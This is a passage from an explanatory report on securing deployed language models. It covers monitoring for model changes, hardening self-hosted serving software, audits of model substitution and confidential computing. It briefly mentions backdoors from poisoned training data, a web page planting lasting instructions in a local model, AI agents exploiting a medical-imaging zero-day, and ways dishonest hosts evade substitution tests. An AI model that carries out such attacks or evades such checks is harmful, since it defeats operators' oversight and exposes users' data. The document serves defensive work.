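| Routing error, from 5 August | Some short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted |
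| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | No request share published; Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lost tokens, from late August | A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token | No request share published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing error was worse for some people than the averages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the person's next messages were likely to go there too.

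The compiler fault had been present for months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared, because parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and produced different rankings, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a second fault. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could also make the fault appear or disappear.

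Anthropic says its monitoring missed these problems partly because the model tends to recover from isolated mistakes. Its evaluations were also too noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

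The low initial rate would have made the routing error hard to catch even with better evaluations. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 100 separate prompts has a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests. Otherwise it will usually include one or two, and their answers may look fine. A test that bypasses the normal routing would never detect the error. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it has added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

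### Detecting changes in the running system

Operators can monitor a model by repeating fixed tests, hashing the weights in memory and comparing replicas. Each method misses some of the changes.

| Change | Fixed test prompts | Hashing weights in memory | Comparing replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Only if a test contains the trigger | No, the approved weights contain it | No, the replicas share the weights |
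| Instruction hidden in a document | No, the tests do not include the document | No | Rarely, both replicas process the same text |
| Altered system prompt | Often, if the tests use the live prompt | No, the prompt needs its own hash | Only if some replicas still use the old prompt |
| Flipped bit in the weights | Usually, if the test compares exact numbers | Yes | Usually, if the flip affects the answer |
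| Chip that computes wrongly | Sometimes | No | Often, if the replicas use different chips |
| Routing or compiler fault | Sometimes, if the tests take the normal route | No | Only if the replicas have different configurations |

The operator sends a fixed set of test prompts to the system at regular intervals and compares the results with those from the approved version. The tests should go through the same gateway as all other requests, so that they also cover the routing, filters and system prompt.

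Random sampling makes small changes hard to see in these tests. Suppose the insurer's assistant begins its answer to a test question with "Yes" 60% of the time, and a fault reduces this to 58%. In ten answers from each version, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need about 9,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At temperature zero, the output may stay the same because "Yes" is still the most probable first word.

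Small changes in a model can be detected from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Some services return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, so a drop from 60% to 58% appears as a change from −0.51 to −0.54. These values also fluctuate slightly with the batch size and the hardware, even when the model has not changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the one-letter prompt "x" several times, average the values for the first token of the answer, and test whether this average differs from the earlier one by more than chance would explain.

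The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that compared sampled answers. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices used in the study, hourly tests would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 for comparing answers. Only 23% of the services the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs. The method also cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless software update, so the operator needs a record of changes to compare with the alarms.

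An operator that runs its own model can check the model's internal values for changes. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed input of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the final layer's output with a stored copy. This detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and added about 1–7.7% to the running time. The outputs must match exactly, so the operator should always run the test with the same batch size on the same type of chip. Otherwise, ordinary rounding differences would cause false alarms.

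Hashing the weights in memory is more thorough, since any flipped bit changes the hash. The operator has to calculate the reference hash from memory just after loading a verified file, because serving software may rearrange or convert the weights, so the file's hash would no longer match. With hourly checks, a corrupted pump model could give wrong predictions for almost an hour. More frequent checks would shorten that time but take more memory bandwidth away from inference.

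The key-value cache needs its own check because it changes with every request. In their earlier *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura calculate a checksum when the software stores a shared block and verify it before each use. If the checksum doesn't match, the software discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 flips they injected, without false alarms and with almost no loss of speed.

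*SANAI* (2026) instead hides check bits in the weights themselves, so they take up no extra memory. One of its designs catches every flip of the highest bit after the sign and half of those in the next bit down. It misses most of the smallest flips, but these do little harm to accuracy.

Comparing the outputs of replicas can reveal a chip that computes wrongly, which hashing cannot. Two replicas are enough to detect a fault, but it takes a third to identify which one disagrees. Running every request this way doubles or triples the computation, as Tung and colleagues note, so the insurer could instead duplicate one request in a hundred. The pump predictor is small enough to run twice every time, and the extra computation is easy to justify for the solvent pump. The replicas should run on separate chips, and the operator should allow for small rounding differences before raising an alarm.

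When a check fails, the operator should take that replica out of service and save its logs and memory before restarting it. Reloading the weights repairs a flipped bit but destroys the evidence of which bit flipped and where. If the saved records show that the same memory address or chip has failed again, the operator can replace the hardware instead of reloading the model every few weeks.

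## What has to be secured when an organisation runs the model on its own servers?

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers holds its own data and its own copy of the weights. If the insurer hosts its assistant itself, employees' questions stay on its own network, and no provider can withdraw the model or change its version. The insurer is also less exposed to breaches at other companies. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a recent breach at Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. The breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. But the insurer has to do the work a provider would have done, including configuring the serving software, installing patches and monitoring for intruders, even at weekends.

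NSA and its partner agencies wrote their April 2024 guidance for organisations that run someone else's model on premises or in a private cloud, especially those that are attractive targets. On management, they advise that the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the AI system's security, and that the model's developer should supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how.

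Later guidance, such as ETSI's standard and NIST's draft overlays, mostly adds structure. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, sorts controls into 15 families and four phases, from design to operation. Eleven families, including access control and logging, appear in every phase, so an operator must keep working on them after launch. RAND also ranks the controls in each phase by how much risk they could remove. This helps a small team decide where to start, although RAND warns that the right order depends on the organisation.

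### An isolated serving environment

The NSA advises operators to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, behind firewalls that admit only traffic on an allow list. The serving software needs this isolation because it processes whatever users send, and a bug in how it handles that input may let an outsider run code on the server.

On 8 November 2026, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, which hosts models for other companies. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, to run code on one inference server. From there the intruder reached an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. The intruder could also have watched requests while the server processed them. Encrypted memory did not prevent this,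 because the malicious code ran inside the protected environment.

An insurer that runs SGLang in its own server room depends on the same software. It could let the inference server reach the retrieval index and the log collector, but not the payroll system or the administrators' machines. An intruder could still read the questions passing through the server, but would find it harder to get further into the network. The NSA also recommends being able to cut all inbound connections at once in a major incident.

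### Interfaces that do not ask for a login

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. It requires no login and, by default, accepts connections only from the same machine. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, changing one setting opens it to the internet.

An administrator can also expose the server by accident. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that the usual command for running Ollama in Docker, a container program, makes it reachable from other machines. A block in ufw, a common Linux firewall, does not prevent this because Docker routes traffic around it. Operators should therefore test their server from another network, such as a phone hotspot, instead of relying on the firewall settings.

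Estimates of how many Ollama servers are open to the internet range from a few thousand to 300,000, mainly because researchers count different things. The internet-scanning company Censys found 21,100 on one day in September 2025 (*Ollama Drama*, 2025). Many were probably honeypots, decoys that imitate a vulnerable server to attract attackers. Without the suspicious ones, about 10,600 remained, and 1,500 of those answered a test question. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 addresses over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and 23,000 addresses produced most of the activity. The security company Cyera estimated 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). Another security company, Rapid7, counted 7,675 on 10 November.

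These figures do not show whether exposure is rising or falling, because they were produced by different methods. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys repeated one broader count, of 44 AI-related products, which rose from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. More than 40% of the July total ran n8n, a tool for automating workflows, so most of these machines may not be model servers.

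Cornelißen reports that 54.8% of the servers in the Rapid7 count carried traces of outsiders, such as models loaded from unknown addresses. On 55 servers, the model list contained file paths pointing to passwords and other secrets. These entries show that intruders were looking for secrets, but not that they obtained them. Some traces dated from June, so nobody had noticed or removed them in five months.

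Attackers find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, such as which models and software versions were installed. Attackers who keep the results will know which servers to try when somebody discovers a new flaw.

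Outsiders who use an open server can run up its owner's electricity bill, and they may also reach data through the model's tools. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the hosts it observed advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software. If the insurer's assistant could search claims files, an outsider might get those files just by asking the assistant.

Setting an access key does not always block requests that lack it. In *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, Chaudary (2026) tested vLLM version 0.33.0 with a key set. The main chat address rejected requests without the key, but another address that also ran the model accepted them. Chaudary blocked access to that address with a proxy, a program in front of the server that forwards only requests to approved addresses.

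A model server needs a login even on an internal network. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a web page reach an unprotected model on the visitor's computer and plant lasting instructions in it. The attacker would not need to get past the company firewall, because the employee's browser is already behind it.

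### Separate identities and encrypted weights

NIST suggests separate identities for pipelines and inference services. These also limit the damage from a break-in, because an intruder who takes over one program gets only that program's rights. The insurer could let its serving software read the weights but not change them. LiteLLM's pipeline lacked this separation in March 2026. Operators should also keep access keys out of logs, where NEAR AI's intruder found two customers' keys.

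The NSA recommends that two people approve any access to the weights, and that administrators use dedicated workstations and phishing-resistant logins.

NSA also advises encrypting weights, outputs and logs on disk, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. Someone who steals a disk or a backup then cannot read the data. However, the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption on disk does not protect them from an intruder who controls the serving software. Encryption also adds a way for the system to fail, because the server cannot load the model without the key. The recovery plan should therefore include a second HSM or a protected copy of the key.

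### Limits on outgoing traffic

Most firewalls concentrate on incoming traffic, but a thief also has to get data out. An inference server usually needs to contact very few outside addresses, so the operator can block all the others. Rapid7 found 1,817 Ollama servers that had loaded a model from a bare IP address. A list of approved download sites would have blocked those downloads, and would probably also have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen passwords to the attackers.

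Limiting outgoing data protects the weights in particular, because they are much larger than the answers. Suppose the insurer's assistant sends 10,000 answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, or 20 megabytes. If a device on the network caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabytes a day, copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take 1,400 days. A thief who compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 would still need 350 days. The cap has to be on a separate device, because an intruder could remove one set on the server. The cap does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable disk.

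### Flaws in serving and cluster software

An intruder can also get in through a bug that bypasses the login. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes two flaws in vLLM that together let an outsider run commands on the server by sending it a malicious video, even if the operator requires an access key. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the affected versions. The other entries below come from NVD (2026), NewMaxx, Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026), and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026).

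| Software and affected versions | Class of flaw | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Memory leak combined with a buffer overflow | An outsider runs commands on the server |
| vLLM, before 0.22.0 | Safety check that fails in one Python mode | A malicious model runs code on the server |
| vLLM, 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | Memory exhaustion | An outsider makes the server run out of memory |
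| SGLang, 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | Code injection | An outsider runs code on the server |
| Ollama, before 0.17.1 | Memory leak | An outsider reads prompts, keys and other users' conversations |

NEAR AI has not said whether its intruder used the SGLang flaw in this table or a different one.

Software that manages groups of servers has had similar problems. Ray, which spreads AI jobs over many machines, accepted jobs without a login by default, and in 2025 criminals used exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The same year, Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw allowed a malicious container to take control of the host machine, so operators should not rely on containers alone to isolate a model they do not trust.

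Operators who install every regular release are often protected before a flaw becomes public. Ollama's developers released their fix on 25 February 2026, 69 days before Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. An operator who updated only after security warnings would probably have stayed vulnerable for those 69 days. NSA's advice also covers hardware, so GPU drivers belong in the same update schedule.

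Testing delays security updates, but it is needed because new serving software can change a model's answers. An organisation can gain time by switching off the vulnerable feature. If the insurer's assistant handles only text, blocking video input would have prevented the vLLM attack while staff tested the new version.

### How AI shortens the time for patching

A patch is useful only if the operator installs it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Attackers can use AI to shorten the time the operator has, either by finding unreported flaws or by comparing a patched program with the previous version to work out what the patch fixed.

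In November 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, flagged a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. AI agents had used the flaw to gain full control of a server, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). It was a zero-day, meaning that no patch existed when the exploitation began. A hospital using the tool could therefore not have patched it in time, but keeping it off the internet would have made it much harder to reach. This single case does not show how often organisations have no time to patch.

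Many operators were already patching too slowly to stop older attacks. Censys found that exposed servers running Jenkins, a program for building software, moved to newer versions at 5–9% a month, with little change when someone disclosed a vulnerability. At a steady 9%, half of them would still be on the old version after seven months. Rapid7 (2026) argues that faster detection and response no longer make up for exposure. This is a good reason to close open interfaces before trying to speed up patching, since closing them also protects against undiscovered flaws.

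### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

Theft of the weights matters only if they are secret. If the insurer runs an open-weight model, a thief could legally download the same file. But a stolen version trained on the insurer's claims may reveal personal data. The most valuable targets are the unreleased models of leading developers, since a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards.

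Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that an organisation at that level could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, which one of the report's authors runs.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
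|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The outside assessment in *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which leaves them open to theft by the most capable states. In their published safety policies, developers have generally planned for level 3 or 4 for powerful models, but these plans do not show which level each company has reached. A later RAND report says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. The report also extends the levels to research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

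Level 5 requires special buildings and hardware that take years to plan and obtain, so a developer that waits until its model is worth a billion-dollar attack will have started too late. The insurer needs far less protection for an open-weight model. Level 2 would be a reasonable minimum, with some level 3 measures against insiders if the model was trained on customers' claims.

### Networks with no outside connection

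Some operators, such as defence ministries and nuclear plants, keep their most sensitive systems on networks with no link to the outside. This removes the risk of leaving an interface open to the internet, but attackers can still get in by other routes. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear site and probably arrived on a USB drive.

Every new model or patch has to arrive by a similar route, so the operator needs a strict procedure for bringing files in:

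1. Staff download the files to a connected computer outside the closed network and check the signatures.
2. They move the files to a separate inspection zone, scan them for malicious code and test the model. NSA recommends this step for imported models on any network.
3. They copy the files to a disc that cannot be rewritten, or send them through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction.
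4. Inside, another person recalculates the hashes and compares them with a list that arrived separately.
5. The operator tests the new version on the hardware that will run it and keeps the old version ready to restore.

Revocation lists have to come in the same way. They list certificates that should no longer be trusted, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. Each list normally gives a date by which the next one is due. If the new list is late, the software can reject everything it can no longer check, which may stop the system, or it can carry on and risk accepting a stolen key. A sensible compromise is to keep running files that the operator has already approved but refuse new ones until the list arrives.

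The age of the software depends mostly on how often updates are delivered. With monthly deliveries and a week of testing, a patch goes into service between one and about five weeks after its release. With deliveries on the first of each month, the Ollama fix of 25 February would have been running by 8 March, well before the flaw became public. With deliveries only in January and July, the server would have stayed vulnerable until 8 July, two months after the disclosure. The delay is less dangerous than on an open network because an attacker first has to get inside, but it is still a risk if an employee or an infected disc can reach the server.

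Isolation also makes monitoring harder. A vulnerability scanner can detect only the flaws listed in the last database delivered to it, and outside specialists cannot log in remotely to investigate. The servers cannot set their clocks over the internet, so the operator needs its own time source. Without one, the software may accept expired certificates or reject valid ones, and investigators may be unable to put log entries from different machines in order.

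The operator can send logs to an outside security team through a data diode that lets data out but not in. This suits the plant with the solvent pump, where the main danger is someone tampering with the predictions, because no commands can enter through the diode. A defence ministry might have to refuse this arrangement, since an intruder could hide secret documents in the logs. If the operator also uses an inward diode for updates, data can again travel in both directions, and the operator has to inspect what passes through each diode.

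## What can a customer verify about a model running in someone else's cloud?

If the insurer moves its assistant from its own server to a provider's cloud interface, it can no longer hash the weights or inspect the machine. It sends questions and receives text, so it has to determine from outside whether the right model produced the answer and who else could have read the question. The evidence it can get ranges from a contract, which is the weakest, to a statement signed by the provider's hardware, which is the strongest.

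### Contracts and audit reports

A contract gives the insurer a remedy if the provider breaks a promise, but the insurer has to discover the breach first. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's cloud service for processing personal data with AI, notes that outsiders generally cannot verify a provider's promise not to log user data. The provider may not know it has broken the promise. A software update might add logging that captures customers' questions, or an engineer investigating a fault might record thousands of requests at the load balancer, the machine that distributes traffic.

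Auditors see more than customers do, but they check only what the provider hires them to check. EY (2026) examined how Apple brings new Private Cloud Compute servers into service and judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026. The examination covered security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not availability. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services and did not test the three outside companies that provide physical security for some of the servers.

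An outside review can also have gaps in the most important areas. When Google launched Private AI Compute, a similar service, it relied on an external audit and planned to add further attestation mechanisms later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), listed several limits to what it covered, including limits to its review of attestation. The insurer should therefore read a report's scope and limitations before its conclusion.

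### What a pinned version fixes

Version pinning, or requesting a fixed version of a model, normally keeps the provider from changing the weights. The provider may still change the serving software, the chips, the default settings or any text it adds before the customer's question. During Anthropic's 2025 incidents, some answers got worse even though the model names stayed the same.

Customers can sometimes detect text added to their prompts from their bills, because providers charge for input tokens. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked many models for today's date through OpenRouter, a marketplace of competing hosts. The question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Five other models gave the correct date although the bill showed no extra tokens, so a normal bill does not rule out added text. Parikh could not tell whether OpenRouter or the models' developers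 had supplied the extra text.

On a marketplace, the customer should also specify which host runs the model. When Parikh requested Llama 4 Maverick ten times without naming a host, four of the bills matched a host that was serving Google's Gemma 4 instead. Naming one host and switching off automatic rerouting prevents this, but the assistant then goes down whenever that host does. The insurer could instead approve two or three hosts and allow rerouting only among them.

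A customer can check whether a pinned version has changed by using "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are tied for most probable. Even a small change in the model can make one of those tokens more likely than the other and so alter the mix of answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports finding such prompts for most of the services tested, and detecting changes at one-thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. The method needs only the returned text, so it also works on services that hide their token probabilities. It shows that something has changed, but the customer has to rely on the provider to explain what.

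### Comparing two samples of answers

To test whether a service runs the model it advertises, a customer needs to compare the service's answers with answers known to come from that model. If the model is open-weight, the customer can run its own copy to generate these reference answers. If the model is closed, they can come only from the developer's official interface, so the customer can check a reseller but not the developer.

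Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two samples as follows:

1. Send the same 25 prompts to the reference model and the service, about ten times each, with random sampling switched on.
2. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and mixed pairs.
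4. Calculate the distance between the samples: reference average + service average − 2 × mixed average.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The distance would be close to zero if both sources were the same model.

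In simulations, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for changes such as watermarking and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. It detected every complete model swap except some between closely related models. For example, it missed a quarter of the swaps in which Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B. This is a serious gap, because a dishonest host can save money by replacing a large model with a smaller one from the same family.

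Parikh's method can also identify the substitute. It compares the model's one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" with the answers that 94 known models usually give. Most models give the same popular words, but each also repeats some unusual ones. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. It matches a model outside the 94 to the nearest one among them.

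### How often services differ from what they advertise

Researchers have tested commercial services with these methods and got very different results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without disclosing how they obtain access. In the table, an endpoint is one company's interface to one model.

| Audit | Endpoints tested | Result |
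|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 for four Llama models, from nine companies | 11 differed detectably from the weights that Meta released |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 from three undisclosed resellers | 11 failed an identity check |
| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 for 13 open models on OpenRouter | 4 did not match, including one clear substitution |

The audits looked for different things, so these figures do not show that substitution has become rarer since 2024. Gao and colleagues could detect quantisation, whereas Parikh checked only which known model was the closest match, so a mildly degraded copy of the right model would pass. Zhang and colleagues chose resellers from a part of the market where 15 of 17 services did not make clear who operated them. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers.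 A hospital that bought through such a reseller could not rely on the model's published scores.

The clear substitution Parikh found was a host offering Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers resembled Gemma's, and two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4. The host billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages, the same as hosts listing Gemma 4, while genuine Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. One of the other three mismatches was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained.

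Differences in quality are a more common problem than outright substitution. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on a short set of maths problems ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B. One host did nearly as well as the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (+0.05). *Token Arena* (2026) reports that scores on a maths test differed by up to 12.5 percentage points among 19 endpoints for one open model, mainly because some hosts offered faster, lower-precision versions.

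The insurer should therefore use its own policy questions to test each host. It should also repeat the tests, because in the study by He and colleagues, the cheapest acceptable host changed within 13 days in 4 of 17 comparisons.

### How the tests fail

An honest host can fail these tests by adding a system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that with added prompts, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected the right model 67% of the time, and another test, which checks how probable each answer is under the reference model, did so 53% of the time. *AgentProv* instead offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. This cut false alarms to 7% and still told the models apart in all 630 pairs of different models, although the false-alarm figures come from only five models.

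A change in a model's settings can also look like the substitution of another model. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. But when the same model's reasoning length changed, the test flagged it 61% of the time. A flagged result is therefore a reason to ask the host about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

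A dishonest host can escape detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, in which the customer runs its own copy of the advertised open-weight model to calculate how improbable each returned answer is. Honest changes in settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for such a shift and then counts the answers that are still very improbable.

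When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The two older tests detected nothing when Mei and colleagues set them to tolerate the same honest variation. But the new test almost never caught one substitute, the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the detection rate was at most 7%, even when it handled a quarter of requests. Such a swap would invalidate the insurer's approval tests, even though it might do little harm.

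*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only test works reliably against a determined provider. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A customer can make this harder by keeping its questions secret and disguising them as ordinary traffic.

A cooperative host could make the check much stronger by sharing the random seed it uses to choose tokens. According to *DiFR* (2025), token choice then becomes nearly deterministic, so the customer can compare the host's output with what its own copy of the model produces from the same seed. This works only if the customer has the model's weights.

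### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing gives the customer evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. The provider's hardware isolates the customer's data from the rest of the machine and signs a record of the software it has loaded. This takes five steps:

1. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system never receives. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
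2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware "measures" its software by calculating hashes. With TDX, one register holds the measurement of the firmware and others hold the rest of the startup software, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.
3. To produce the attestation, the hardware signs these measurements with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values. If they match, a key management system releases the key that decrypts the weights or the customer's data. If they differ, the machine never gets the key.
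5. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode and provides a separate attestation. As Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain, it releases its session keys only after the whole chain of attestations passes. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

If the insurer rents such a machine for a model it has trained on claims, it can upload the encrypted weights and keep the key in its own building until the attestation arrives. An administrator who had altered the startup software would then have only the encrypted file.

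The standard measurements cover startup software and may not include the weights. Google lets customers add measurements of their own programs to one of the registers, so the insurer's software could hash the weights and record the result there. If the provider supplies the model, it also has to publish the expected hashes and let outsiders inspect the serving software. Otherwise the customer can check that the signature is valid but cannot tell what the signed hash represents.

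Google Cloud offers to check attestations itself, which is convenient, but a customer who distrusts Google should run its own verifier or hire an independent one.

Even a correct attestation says nothing about bugs in the approved software, such as the flaw that let in NEAR AI's intruder.

### Isolation from other customers

If the insurer rents a whole confidential virtual machine, the hardware separates the machine's memory from other customers' memory. Renting the whole GPU as well keeps other customers from running Rowhammer attacks on it.

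The protection is weaker when the insurer sends questions to a shared model. The provider's software may process several customers' questions in the same batch, inside one protected virtual machine. The hardware protects that machine from the host, but only software separates the customers inside it, so a bug could send one customer's text to another. The insurer can ask whether the provider offers a dedicated copy of the model and whether customers share a key-value cache. It can also open two test accounts and try to reach one account's documents from the other. This test would reveal badly set permissions, but probably not a rare batching fault.

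### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with and without it. Inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput when they configured the software well, and 30–40% in some standard configurations. They work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in a low figure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), an earlier study at ETH Zurich, found a loss of 4–8% on the older H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

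The loss comes mostly from communication with the GPU, which calculates almost as fast as before. Sending it one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with encryption and 3.45 without, and each token in a simulated model needed about 181 instructions. Sending them one at a time made each step 2.41 times slower. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a unit, each step took only 4% longer.

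Configuration therefore makes a large difference to the budget. An operator that needs 100 accelerators without confidential computing would need about 103 with it if the loss is 3%, and about 154 if the loss is 35%.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device gets a short list of available servers from a load balancer. It compares each server's attested measurements with a public log of approved software, and encrypts the request so that only servers with matching measurements can read it. If an Apple employee installed altered software on a server, devices would not send data to that server.

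The log is tamper-evident, like Sigstore's. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but gives itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to do so. A device may therefore trust software that nobody outside the company has examined yet.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. They delete a user's data after answering, and each restart makes any leftover data on the disk unreadable. This design protects users from curious staff, but it removes tools engineers normally use to diagnose an outage.

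Apple assumes that an attacker might gain physical access to a server. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and tries to prevent anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential replaces the user's identity. An attacker who controlled one server would get a small share of all requests, but could not choose whose.

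In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company reduces dependence on any single supplier by keeping a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service and requiring attestation from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

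### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected memory of current servers. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Some values produce recognisable encrypted patterns, which the attacker can gradually match to their contents. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

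WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks from the same year, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those technologies. An attacker could then run a customer's job outside the protected environment while the customer still received a valid attestation.

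Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Both positions are consistent with what the companies promised, but many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the provider, which has physical access to every server.

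### What remains for a customer who distrusts the data centre

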